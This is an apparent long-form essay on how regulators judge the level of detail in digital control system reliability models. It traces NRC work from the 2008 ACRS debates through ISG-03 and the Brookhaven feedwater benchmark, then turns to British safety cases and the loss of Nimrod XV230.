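In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (2008), Apostolakis complained about the length of the list, saying "52 of anything is too many." He suspected that the entries overlapped. He then asked what "level of detail" meant. Martinez-Guridi replied that a model should contain enough detail to capture every feature that can affect the system's reliability, but admitted that the team did not know which features those were. Apostolakis asked how anyone could then tell another analyst that a model did not have enough detail.

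Louis Chu, also of Brookhaven, suggested treating the criteria as those a perfect model should satisfy. Apostolakis objected that the team did not know what a perfect model looked like either. He compared the criterion to saying that he should love his mother. He thought a criterion had to be practical, meaning that somebody could use it to do something.

Mario Bonaca, another member, was less critical. He could accept the criterion as "a pretty coarse gate" that would stop a model poor enough to miss a major feature. Martinez-Guridi agreed that the purpose was to show whether something important was missing.

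On Bonaca's reading, the criterion can still justify rejecting a model. The 2007 trial had already shown this was possible, because the Brookhaven team could see that a model without communication or voting was too coarse, even though it did not know the right level of detail in general. Apostolakis's objection still holds for accepting a model, since a reviewer may find no gap either because the model is complete or because the reviewer does not know what to look for. In the view of Dennis Bley, a member with long experience of PRA, an analyst can judge the necessary detail by understanding how the equipment has failed and what can go wrong. Without that understanding, he said, applying the criterion would produce a very big fault tree for a circuit breaker.

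Bley also doubted that more detail makes a model more accurate. In the early years of nuclear PRA, analysts had modeled diesel generators down to individual wires and contacts. Every such analysis he had seen gave failure probabilities far higher than plants actually experienced. He suspected that the data did not fit the parts, or that small pessimistic assumptions had added up.

Kuritzky had seen the same thing in his own work. But he said that analysts of diesel generators could fall back on data for whole generators, and there was not enough such data for digital systems. Martinez-Guridi argued that a digital component may fail in ways nobody has thought of, so the team had no choice but to examine it closely. Kuritzky acknowledged that the detail might make little difference to the final number. In that case, analysts could return to simpler models, knowing what they could safely leave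 out.

The discussion only briefly covered whether the NRC meant reviewers to use the 52 entries as a checklist. Kuritzky said that "criteria" might be a misleading word and that the list might provide input to guidance. The next part of his answer is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have been saying that the list would not be a checklist when Apostolakis interrupted him.

### Failure modes before probabilities

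The criteria required a model to include software failures, but Brookhaven's own project did not quantify them. Apostolakis had discovered this on page 106 of the draft and was displeased, because he thought software was the main reason to study digital systems. Kuritzky explained that the project covered only established methods, and that none existed for quantifying software failures. The team did run the real control software to see how it responded to hardware faults. It also modeled a software failure as a common cause failure of both processors, but did not try to establish its failure rate.

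A model like that would meet the criterion on accounting for software failures if a reviewer checked only that the failure was included, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about how much software adds to the risk. Bonaca doubted that analysts could separate the two subjects even when listing failures. He expected that repeating the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) with software errors included would produce a substantially different result.

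The staff had also decided to remove an appendix on how software fails, which came from an earlier Brookhaven project. Bley called it the most interesting part of the report. Michael Cheok of the NRC said that keeping it would suggest the staff had done more work on software reliability than they had. Bley replied that the state of the art already allowed people to look for and categorize software failure modes, even if nobody could quantify them.

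Completeness was a problem for hardware as well. Bonaca read out a passage from the draft which said that another analyst might carry out an FMEA of the same system and find a different set of failure modes. One of the most important criteria asks for a systematic method that gives confidence that the failure modes are "as complete as possible", but two competent analysts could each have that confidence in different sets.

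Guarro gave a reason to expect this. An FMEA can trace only the failures the analyst has assumed, and the same was true of the simulation Brookhaven had built for its test system. He advised combining them with a method that works backwards from the unwanted outcome, which gives at least some idea of the range of possibilities. In its conclusions, the subcommittee found no evidence in the draft that traditional PRA methods were enough to identify the failure modes of digital systems.

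Apostolakis, Bley and Guarro all wanted the NRC to understand failure modes first, but they differed over how to treat probability. Apostolakis doubted that he would ever see a convincing probability of software failure. Engineers correct a software fault once they find it, so he questioned whether a failure rate for what remained made sense. He wanted a few competent people to spend about six months settling whether probability applied to software failure before the NRC paid for more models that assumed it did. He was open to being wrong and suggested one possible use for probability. A designer might decide not to protect against an extreme combination of plant conditions because it is so unlikely, and the probability of those conditions would then be part of the probability that the software fails.

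A year earlier, Apostolakis had put more weight on the case for numbers. At the end of the 2007 meeting, Bob Enzinna, a PRA specialist from the reactor company AREVA, said that nobody would ever put a precise probability on software failure. Apostolakis replied that one should still be able to say something about the reliability of a whole software-controlled system without isolating the software's share. Otherwise, he said, the first piece of software in a plant would make PRA impossible. These positions are compatible but lead to different criteria, since one would require a separate number for software and the other only a defensible number for the system.

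Bley thought Apostolakis's study could not come first, because nobody could work out the principles without having looked closely at how software, hardware and their interactions fail. He also questioned whether finding a fault eliminates it. Engineers might fix one specific cause, but the same category of failure would remain and could recur when the data arrived a little differently. Apostolakis believed Brookhaven, Ohio State and others had already done enough of this work to support at least a provisional conclusion.

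Guarro was the most favourable to probability, although he gave it another meaning. Nobody can test software for every situation or forever, so developers need a way to decide when to stop. He proposed measuring how well the tests have explored the conditions the software will meet, including those at the edge of what its designers had in mind. He drew on NASA's experience of missions lost when the software had no coding error and did what its designers specified, but the design was wrong. Tests that only compare a program with its specification would pass such software.

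The three agreed more closely about the data on hardware. Chu showed the subcommittee failure rates for one memory component from several sources, and they differed by about a factor of a thousand. For a processing unit, the combined estimate had an error factor of 339. In PRA, an error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. In the distribution Chu used, the 5th percentile is below the median by the same factor, so the range between the two percentiles covers a factor of 339², or about 115,000.

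Guarro said that the data meant essentially nothing with a spread like that. Apostolakis wanted the report to be more precise, because analysts can work with large uncertainty. He was bothered that the sources disagreed so much, which suggested that they were describing different components. Kuritzky pointed out that a manufacturer might have good records for its own product. Guarro agreed, and said that the manufacturer would then have to prove it.

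The list only partly reflects this distinction. Under one entry, generic data should come from the same general type of component, and "wide uncertainty bounds are expected". A reviewer could take a range of 115,000 to 1 as meeting that expectation. The reviewer would find the problem by applying other entries, which cover whether the components were used in similar applications and where the database's figures came from.

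### From criteria to "desirable characteristics"

The subcommittee asked the staff to revisit the list, saying that some criteria dealt with issues "for which current methods may not be available" and others were "somewhat vague" (Antonescu, 2008, *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*). The minutes attribute these comments to the subcommittee, not to any one member. The staff replied that they had revisited the criteria and that the "principal change" was to rename them "desirable characteristics of digital system reliability models".

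The new name does answer the complaint about missing methods. A regulator can't reasonably fail every applicant for not doing something that nobody can do, but it can still say that it would like to see it done. The final report acknowledges that methods or data may not exist for some of the characteristics, and that the relevance of others is debatable.

The criteria were barely less vague by October. In April, Martinez-Guridi had told Apostolakis that a model needed enough detail to capture the features that can affect reliability. In October, Chu and colleagues published nearly the same statement as a criterion, so Apostolakis could have asked the same question about it.

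Calling the items "desirable characteristics" also left reviewers without a rule for handling a missing one. An applicant who fails a criterion fails the review, at least in principle, but a missing desirable characteristic only makes the model less than ideal. The published list has no weights or minimum set, so a systematic search for failure modes counts the same as a note on data sources. The paper still anticipated that regulators would use the list. It said the characteristics could eventually be used, in whole or in part, alongside the NRC's general requirements for PRA quality, and the draft list had already influenced interim guidance for NRC staff.

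Two committee members made arguments that favoured publishing an imperfect list. Otto Maynard, who had seen aviation wait for permission to use better digital equipment, warned in 2007 that if the NRC took too long, the matter would be settled by default. He expected that people would eventually have to make judgements with the best information they had. Thomas Kress took a similar view on how different a backup system must be from the main one. He doubted that anyone would ever calculate the answer, and supported using expert judgement to list the attributes a system should have. A list of characteristics suits that approach if its users know which items they can trade against others.

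The most useful advice on level of detail is in the text accompanying the list, where Chu and colleagues explain that the right level depends on the decision. If a plant proposes to replace an analog shutdown system with a digital one, comparing how often each fails as a whole may be enough, as long as realistic data exist and the new system brings no new dependencies. If the plant proposes to remove some of the redundancy inside each channel, the model has to represent that redundancy. Choosing between two communication protocols requires a model that represents the differences between them. A reviewer can use this advice because it narrows the question from all possible features to those relevant to the proposed change.

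It doesn't remove every difficulty. In June 1999 a single data line stuck at one value in the collision-avoidance system of a Korean cargo aircraft and contributed to a near miss with a British passenger jet. A fault in one bit can therefore matter, but modelling every bit may not be feasible, so Chu and colleagues suggested the microprocessor as a possible lowest level. An analyst may find no data even at that level. The entry on level of detail asks for a model detailed enough to show the important features and for data at the same level, and it acknowledges that these two demands can conflict. For such cases it gives the same advice as Aldemir and colleagues, which is to vary the uncertain numbers.

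## 2008 to 2026: How much detail nuclear reviewers ask for

Brookhaven's draft criteria influenced a short guide for NRC reviewers before the final list was published. The guide, NRC's *Review of New Reactor Digital Instrumentation and Control Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, came out on 11 August 2008, four months after the meeting that led to the "somewhat vague" complaint. NRC staff call it ISG-03. ISG stands for interim staff guidance, which reviewers use until the agency updates its permanent manual.

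The NRC staff needed guidance quickly. Under the agency's newer licensing rules, a new reactor must have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so applicants were submitting models of digital systems whether or not engineers agreed on how to build such models. The agency's general guide to PRA quality had little on digital systems and did not cover how detailed the models should be. Early applicants had modelled their digital controls coarsely because the technology was changing fast and they did not want to commit to a design years before construction.

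Reviewers could use ISG-03 to look for weak points in a new design, such as a failure mode nobody had analysed or a component that needed closer attention in service. It gave them no basis for approving changes that raised a plant's risk or relaxed a fixed design rule. The staff thought it "premature" to base such decisions on risk calculations for digital systems, and saw the large uncertainties as a reason to keep diverse backups and safety margins.

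They also admitted that they were "not yet confident" about how to match particular decisions to levels of PRA detail. They thought that assuming the worst wherever information was missing would not solve this problem, because such a bounding analysis can misrepresent which parts of the plant matter most and can leave out failures that only digital systems have.

### What a reviewer can check

The table paraphrases the twelve guidelines. The right-hand column judges each one by its wording alone.

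| What the reviewer looks for | Can the reviewer check it directly? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The digital part gets a normal PRA review, with effort in proportion to how much the applicant relies on the results | No, "proportional" is a judgement |
| 2. The search for failure modes is "systematic and comprehensive" | No |
| 3. The applicant identifies common cause failures and justifies how it groups them | Partly: the groups are visible, but missing ones are not |
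| 4. The applicant runs "a number of sensitivity studies" on uncertain data and assumptions | Partly: there is no set number or range |
| 5. The equipment can work in the conditions the PRA assumes | Yes, from test records |
| 6. The PRA addresses fire, earthquakes, floods and high winds | Yes, at least whether it mentions them |
| 7. The treatment of failed control-room displays is acceptable | No |
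| 8. Assumptions are realistic, with sound and documented reasons | Only the documentation |
| 9. Operators' recovery actions are acceptable and allow for lost instruments and limited time | Partly |
| 10. The applicant used and documented a method for quantifying software failures | Yes, but any method passes |
| 11. The plant's reliability programme includes the PRA's key assumptions | Mostly, by comparing two documents |
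| 12. The effort spent on reviewing data matches the use of the results | No |

The second guideline matters most for level of detail, and the staff knew it was hard to apply. They warned in the same paragraph that failure modes, causes and effects in digital systems often overlap and sometimes contradict one another. A reviewer can check whether an analysis is "systematic" by seeing whether the analyst went through every component by a stated procedure. To call the result "comprehensive", the reviewer needs some idea of what a full list would contain.

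By contrast, a reviewer can check in minutes whether an analysis meets the tenth guideline. But because there is no accepted method to compare against, an analyst could claim to have met it by picking a small number and writing down how they picked it.

ISG-03 also has ten extra steps for reviewers who need to look more closely, for instance during an audit. Many of these are more concrete than the main twelve. For example, the applicant should explain why each channel is or isn't in a common cause group, and should model the effects of a failed network on every system that uses it. Another step deals with counting the benefit of self-tests twice. Suppose a circuit card fails 100 times in a billion hours and its self-test catches 90 percent of those failures before they do harm. A database that counts only the uncaught failures lists 10. An analyst who then takes off 90 percent again gets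 1, a tenth of the correct figure. Any reviewer who has the database's documentation should catch this error.

It is odd that the instruction to verify physical and logical dependencies is one of the extra steps, because a reviewer may have no reason to look more closely until somebody has found a dependency. The third guideline partly overlaps with this instruction.

An appendix describes what NRC staff had learned from earlier reviews. In the PRA for the AP1000 reactor, shared software failures seemed to contribute little to the risk because the vendor had assumed that the software was highly reliable. The staff varied that assumption, found that it was very important, and then imposed requirements on how the vendor would develop the software.

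As an example with invented numbers, suppose a plant's calculated chance of core damage is 1 in 10 million per year, and software accounts for 1 percent of that because the analyst put its failure probability at one in a million. A ranking based on this calculation would put software near the bottom. But if the true failure probability is one in 10,000, software's contribution is a hundred times larger and the plant's total risk is roughly double the calculated figure.

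The interim guidance lasted almost eleven years. In January 2016, NRC staff incorporated it into section 19.0 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual for reviewing reactor applications. They withdrew the separate document on 17 May 2019 because they no longer needed it, according to *Final Interim Staff Guidance DI&C-ISG-03* (2019).

### The feedwater benchmark

Brookhaven then built a detailed model of a real type of system and graded the model against the lab's own list of criteria. NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009) shows how much work that level of detail takes.

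The reactor in the study heats water in two steam generators, and each generator has a digital system that keeps its water level steady. Two identical computers read the water level, the feedwater flow and the steam flow. The main computer calculates how far to open the feedwater valve and how fast to run the pump, and separate controllers pass those commands on. The backup computer copies the controllers' outputs so it can take over smoothly. Each computer has its own watchdog timer.

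The team defined failure as losing automatic control within a year of full-power operation, even if the operators could have controlled the feedwater by hand.

Brookhaven divided the computers and controllers into parts such as memory chips, signal converters and multiplexers (which select among several signals), because public failure data existed at that level. This gave 421 individual failures, of which 112 disable the system on their own. The other 309 leave it running with a fault, so the team followed each with a second failure in a different part, and then a third.

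| Failures in a row | Sequences generated | Sequences that disable the system | Combined probability in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 421 | 112 | 0.051 |
| Two | 128,779 | 39,497 | 0.023 |
| Three | 36,844,679 | 11,972,960 | 0.0052 |

After a system survives one failure, about 400 others are still possible, so adding another failure to the analysis makes the list of sequences roughly 300 times longer. Including a fourth failure would have produced about ten billion sequences.

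The extra sequences add little to the total. The 112 single failures account for about 65 percent of the calculated failure probability of 0.079, and the 12 million triple failures for less than 7 percent. The team stopped at three because the sequences in which the system survives three failures have a combined probability of only 0.02, which is the most that longer sequences could add.

A much coarser model might have produced nearly the same total. Many of the single failures are losses of memory, clock signals or data connections inside the valve and pump controllers, which have no duplicates, so a model with one box for each controller would have captured them. But it would have missed much of what the team learned about how the system behaves after a failure.

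### Why it took a simulation

The team first traced the failures by hand. This was often difficult even for single failures, because documents were missing and the software's logic was complicated, and it was not feasible for combinations of failures. So the team built a simulation around the control system's own source code. The simulation changed a signal as a given failure would, let the software respond, and applied six rules to decide whether the system had lost automatic control. The team checked the results against its hand analysis for all the single failures and some of the longer sequences.

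An analyst normally builds a fault tree to find the combinations that cause a failure, but here the simulation had already found them. Only the arithmetic was left, and the team used a Markov model for it because the order of failures mattered, which made a fault tree a poor fit.

The order in which two failures occur can determine whether the system loses automatic control. For example, one failure makes a feedwater flow signal to the main computer read far too high, and another jams the backup computer's signal converter. If the flow signal fails first, the main computer hands control to the backup. When the converter then jams, the backup fails too and the system loses automatic control. If the converter jams first, the main computer has a record that the backup is out of service, so it keeps control and uses its second flow signal. The team found 510 pairs of this type.

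An earlier failure can even protect the system from a later one. A false signal that the feedwater valve is under manual control disables the system if the main computer is in charge, but has no effect if an earlier failure has already made the main computer hand over to the backup. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this, because in such a tree, adding another failure to a set that disables the system never makes it work again.

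The simulation also exposed two potential design weaknesses that the plant's own hazard analysis had missed. In one, a fault in the valve controller's output circuit signals to both computers that the main computer has failed, while the controller's own logic still registers the main computer as healthy. The main computer stops calculating and copies the controller's output. The controller still takes its commands from the main computer, so the two pass the same old value back and forth. The backup computer calculates new commands, but they never reach the valve. The team had expected this fault to cause, at worst, a switch to the backup, and an analyst doing an FMEA by hand would probably have expected the same.

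The detailed model was also useful for comparing design features. Removing the backup computer raises the failure probability from 0.079 to 0.15. Removing the software that checks sensor signals against each other and against their normal ranges raises it to 0.31, while removing the watchdog timers raises it only to 0.088.

Even so, the NRC report calls the model unsuitable for regulatory decisions. The model's software failure rate was an arbitrary placeholder, and it used the same uncertain hardware data as before. The team could not complete the double-counting check from ISG-03 because it could not tell whether the database's failure rates already accounted for self-testing.

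The model predicts 0.083 failures per system per year, or about five in 30 years for a reactor with two such systems. The plant had reported one matching failure in 30 reactor-years. The model may overestimate failures, as Bley had warned the advisory subcommittee that very detailed models tend to do. But this rough comparison can't confirm that, because the model counts every switch to manual control as a failure, and operators may have handled some of those switches without a reportable event.

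Aldemir's team had also modelled the feedwater system, using dynamic methods and dividing it into larger parts. NRC acknowledged in the foreword to *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies*, published in February 2009, that PRA specialists still had not agreed on how much detail digital systems require. Brookhaven found that the two projects' failure probabilities for an eight-hour period were of the same order of magnitude. Loss of power was a major contributor in the dynamic models because Aldemir's team had assumed that the computers and controllers share one power source, whereas Brookhaven had assumed separate sources. Resolving that difference would have required a wiring diagram rather than a longer list of components.

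### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Suppose two reviewers receive a coarse model of the feedwater system, with one box for each computer and one for each controller. They may disagree about whether it has enough detail if they have different views of what the detail is for.

If the purpose is to expose dependencies, as several of the extra steps in ISG-03 imply, both reviewers will see that the two computers run identical software and will reject the model if it treats the computers' failures as independent. They are less likely to agree about the valve controller. One reviewer might ask what happens when the controller and the computers have conflicting records of which computer is in charge. The other might never think of it, as the plant's own analysts apparently hadn't. Their verdicts could therefore differ wherever only one of them knows to look for a dependency.

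Aldemir and colleagues had suggested that a model should be detailed enough to show how the design meets existing rules. Under this test, two reviewers working through the same standard clause by clause should usually reach the same verdict. But the rules may not cover the risk in question. Feedwater control is not classed as a safety system, so a standard such as IEEE 603 does not apply to it. The coarse model would pass easily, although a plant's PRA includes loss of feedwater among the events that can start an accident.

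Compliance can still be useful evidence. *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps* (Azarm and Khericha, 2020), a contractor report for the NRC, recommended checking whether a design meets the NRC's rules on backup and diversity before modelling the risk of common cause failures. Data on these failures in digital systems are so scarce that a design's defences against them are some of the best evidence of how likely they are.

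The nuclear industry's preferred answer is that a model needs enough detail for the decision at hand. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, turned this into a procedure in *Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2012). Key parts of the procedure draw on work by Bob Enzinna, the AREVA specialist who spoke at the 2007 meeting.

In the nine-step procedure, PRA specialists and digital control specialists first work out which plant equipment the digital system commands, how the system can fail, and where one fault could affect several functions. The PRA specialists then build a simple model that represents the whole digital system as a few large blocks. They vary the blocks' failure probabilities and add detail only where the plant's risk changes substantially. The control specialists estimate failure probabilities from the design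 of the system and its protective features. The specialists then recalculate the risk and review the results together. If changes to the digital model barely affect the plant's risk because other equipment protects the plant, the model already has enough detail.

For example, if a cooling pump fails once in 100 demands and its digital controller once in 10,000, together they fail on about 1.01 percent of demands. Even if the controller actually fails ten times as often, the total is only about 1.1 percent, so modeling the controller in detail would be a waste of effort.

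The plant could also have a second cooling system with a different pump, which also fails once in 100 demands, and use the same controller for both. The two pumps would fail together once in 10,000 demands, and the controller would add another 1 in 10,000. If the controller were ten times worse, the total would rise from 2 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The controller therefore deserves a detailed model in this plant, even though it is the same device.

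The procedure can fail if the analyst hasn't discovered that the two cooling systems share a controller. Without the shared controller in the model, the sensitivity test makes the result look insensitive, and an analyst following the procedure then stops. The industry's answer therefore still depends on a good search for dependencies.

To reach the same conclusion, two reviewers who follow EPRI's procedure also need to test the same range and agree on what counts as a substantial change. For the AP1000, software appeared unimportant or very important depending on its assumed failure probability. A reviewer who tried only a slightly higher probability might accept the simple model, while one who tried a probability a hundred times higher might reject it. They could also disagree about bounding estimates, which EPRI endorsed where information is missing. ISG-03 warned reviewers that such estimates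 can hide important results.

Azarm and Khericha recommended a similar graded approach, in which the level of detail and the quality of the data depend on how the applicant wants to use the PRA. At a minimum, they said, a model of a system that starts safety equipment must include two failure modes, failing to respond when needed and starting equipment when not called for. Two reviewers would easily agree on whether a model includes both. For control systems, which have to keep adjusting equipment as conditions change, they thought that further failure modes might be necessary.

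They doubted that existing guidance was enough for consistent reviews. The NRC's general process for using risk information could apply to digital systems as it stood, but its guidance on the acceptability of digital PRAs was too limited. They recommended improving that guidance through pilot applications. This was twelve years after ISG-03 and four years after its guidelines entered the permanent manual.

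The industry's answer seems the most sensible of the three, since even Brookhaven's very large model was useful for only some purposes. For reviewers to apply it consistently, the NRC would have to set the test range and the threshold before the applicant does the calculations, and require a separate search for shared equipment and software.

### Risk arguments become acceptable

For three decades, the NRC's policy on common cause failure in digital safety systems largely avoided this problem. The 1993 policy required applicants to analyse each postulated common cause failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different means of performing that function. The NRC expected such failures to be relatively rare, but a low probability did not exempt applicants from the requirement.

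On 10 August 2022, NRC staff proposed letting applicants justify their backup with risk arguments. The proposal covered the most safety-significant systems, and the commissioners approved it with edits on 25 May 2023, according to the NRC's web page *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*.

In 2008 the staff considered decisions of this kind premature. Now the level of detail in a PRA can affect whether a plant has to install a diverse backup. An applicant benefits from a model that makes the backup look unnecessary, and can easily produce one, even by accident, by leaving out a shared fault.

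NRC gave reviewers the new policy in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). When NRC put the draft out for comment, it explained that applicants must identify and address potential common cause failures, then work out how any they had not prevented would affect the plant. The 2024 version adds risk-assessment specialists to the supporting reviewers, where the previous version listed only specialists in reactor and containment systems and in human factors. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff agreed to use the terms in the commissioners' decision where the guidance had used different words for the same concepts.

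Guidance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant is less settled. According to its web page, the NRC was still planning in August 2025 to revise the 2021 review guide for these reactors' control systems. The staff wanted more experience with applicants first, partly to learn what guidance would help them use risk information to select critical safety functions.

Limerick was a weak test of the new approach. Constellation assumed the shared software failure would occur, so the reviewers did not have to decide how detailed a probability model of the software should be.

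In March 2026, the NRC released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). In June, it published Liu and Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which still counts common cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the main challenges. An applicant who wants to use a risk argument in place of a backup will therefore have to defend the argument's failure probabilities as well as its level of detail.

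## 2009 to 2020: British safety cases after the Nimrod crash

Because software failure probabilities are uncertain, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that a plant's operator may claim for a computer-based system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, sets the starting limit at about three failures in every ten demands, which gives the operator almost no credit for the system. The operator must justify any claim of higher reliability. With current techniques, even a very good case can't support a claim of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based system.

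A plant that aims for no more than one failure in 100,000 demands would therefore need a second, different system. If the function is among the most important for safety and needs diverse systems, ONR expects at least one of them to work without a computer.

ONR also warns inspectors about plants that claim a low failure probability by multiplying the probabilities for several weak systems. If three minor control systems each fail three times in ten, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together 27 times in 1,000. But a software fault that affects all three is hard to rule out, so ONR's lower limit on the failure probability claimed for the whole group is about one in ten.

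### The two legs of ESS.27

The plant's safety case can claim better than the starting limit only if it satisfies ESS.27, one of the principles ONR uses to assess nuclear sites. This principle applies wherever a system's reliability depends significantly on software, and it has two parts, called "legs".

The first leg, production excellence, covers how the developer made the system. It requires evidence of good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system, including use of current software standards, a modern quality management system and tests of every function. Before installation, people who had no part in the specification or design must check the system against its specification. After installation, the system must be demonstrated again with the plant itself, and the people who devise this demonstration must have had no part in specifying, designing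 or making the system.

The second leg, independent confidence-building, covers the finished product. A team independent of the suppliers examines the final software, for instance by static analysis (studying the code without running it), and checks the specification, design process and test programme. Where practicable, the team should use different methods from the supplier's. It normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own checks, so the evidence applies to the version the plant will install.

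Statistical testing can contribute to either leg. In ONR's example, about 46,000 tests without a failure would show with 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. ONR still wants the case for software to rest mainly on other evidence, such as analysis of the code.

A strong leg can make up for some weakness in the other, but ONR requires both to be sound. When inspectors or the plant's operator find a weakness in production, the operator has to add a "compensating activity" to address it. For example, if a supplier has no records of its code reviews, the operator could compensate by running a static analysis tool on the code. It could not then present the same analysis as its independent check, which would have to be suitably different, such as analysis with another tool. Otherwise, any fault that the first tool can't detect would get past both legs, much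 as a fault in a shared program gets past two redundant channels.

Results from the second leg can also undermine the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, correcting them is not enough. For example, if its methods catch about half of all faults and it finds twenty, about twenty more probably remain. ONR therefore requires the plant to go back through the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

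The review assesses an argument, so a missing item does not always mean failure. A plant may depart from a standard if it justifies the departure and shows that the system still meets its safety objectives. A plant can also present every item and still fail if the independent team's findings cast doubt on the rest.

The drawback is that a lot depends on the inspector, because ONR does not define "sound" or say how many faults are "significant". For custom-built systems, it recommends discussing the outline case early and fixing the techniques for the whole project, which at least settles part of the standard before anyone knows the results. For the highest class of system, another group of qualified people must judge whether the independent checks were rigorous enough.

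### Letting risk set the depth of review

ONR adjusts its expectations to the safety class of the system. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) goes further and sets out a method for deciding how much of a safety case to examine. It covers changes to an operational service and has six phases:

1. The assessor learns what the change involves and checks that the case is suitable for assessment.
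2. The assessor identifies the risks that will determine the depth of the review. For the lowest grades of risk, the review can stop here.
3. The assessor examines the parts of the case that apply throughout the change.
4. The assessor judges whether the organisation can and will make the change as planned.
5. The assessor examines each transitional stage, since the service may have to keep running while engineers replace parts of it.
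6. The assessor records each concern as a comment or, if the case would be unacceptable while the concern remained, as a deficiency.

The risks in the second phase include features of the project and the organisation, which the authority's earlier rules for air traffic software left out. But the authority says its methods for adjusting the depth of review are "not formally defined" because nobody yet understands well enough how to adjust it.

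Most of the checks an assessor can choose from are what the authority calls "syntactic". They test whether the necessary parts of an argument are correct and fit together. The authority says competent people must therefore interpret the findings. An assessor who did not know the system could complete these checks and learn little about whether it was safe.

Basing the rigour of a review on the risk a safety case claims can be circular. If a case contains major errors and concludes that a very dangerous system poses almost no risk, the regulator would give it the lightest review and probably miss the errors. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors, uses a similar example to explain why rigour should instead depend on the greatest harm the system could do and on how likely the case is to be wrong.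 Inexperienced developers make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, but the working group warns that very experienced ones may become complacent.

The Civil Aviation Authority likewise considers how dangerous a change is and how likely its safety case is to contain errors. If assessors find that they misunderstood the risks, they return to the second phase and plan the review again.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

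On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review of the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

The fire started in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from the engines, ran through the compartment. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is "at least as likely as not" that no component failed. In that case, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed, and an FMEA that considered only broken components would not have included this accident.

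The design flaws dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave believed that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

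According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable".

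In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The case had cost several hundred thousand pounds, but very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held that belief treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry's logistics organisation was also under pressure to cut its output costs by 20 percent in five years.

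### How a complete case missed the fire

A fire in the compartment could destroy the aircraft only if fuel got in, something ignited it, and the fire could not be put out. The safety case contained a reassuring statement on each point. The table compares these statements with the facts the Military Aviation Authority later set out. The last column lists places where a reviewer might have found those facts.

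| What the safety case stated | What was true | Where a reviewer could have looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance records |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it in flight to supply extra air conditioning | Aircrew |
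| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition | The aircraft |
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system | The aircraft or its drawings |

The hazard's entry listed causes, a probability and several protective measures, and the project team's work added a rating and sign-off. A reviewer who checked only whether each required part was present would have found them all. Listing a fire suppression system that did not exist was especially harmful because, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, it could discourage people from thinking further about the fire.

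Some of the errors were easy to check. If the rate of one leak in a million hours applied to a whole aircraft, one leak a fortnight, or 26 a year, would require 26 million flying hours a year. That is nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night all year. If the rate applied to each coupling, the gap between the estimate and the records would be smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings. Either way, a reviewer who compared the rate with the maintenance records would have had good reason to question it.

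The safety case did not mention the most likely source of the fuel. A valve just ahead of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and enter through joints and seals. This had happened before, so a reviewer might have found the omission by comparing the safety case with past incidents, but not by checking only the statements in it.

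Haddon-Cave's review listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices. Cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, a weakness shared by Brookhaven's unweighted count of 48 criteria. They described ageing aircraft as the designers had intended them to be. Audits examined the process of producing a case and seldom its substance.

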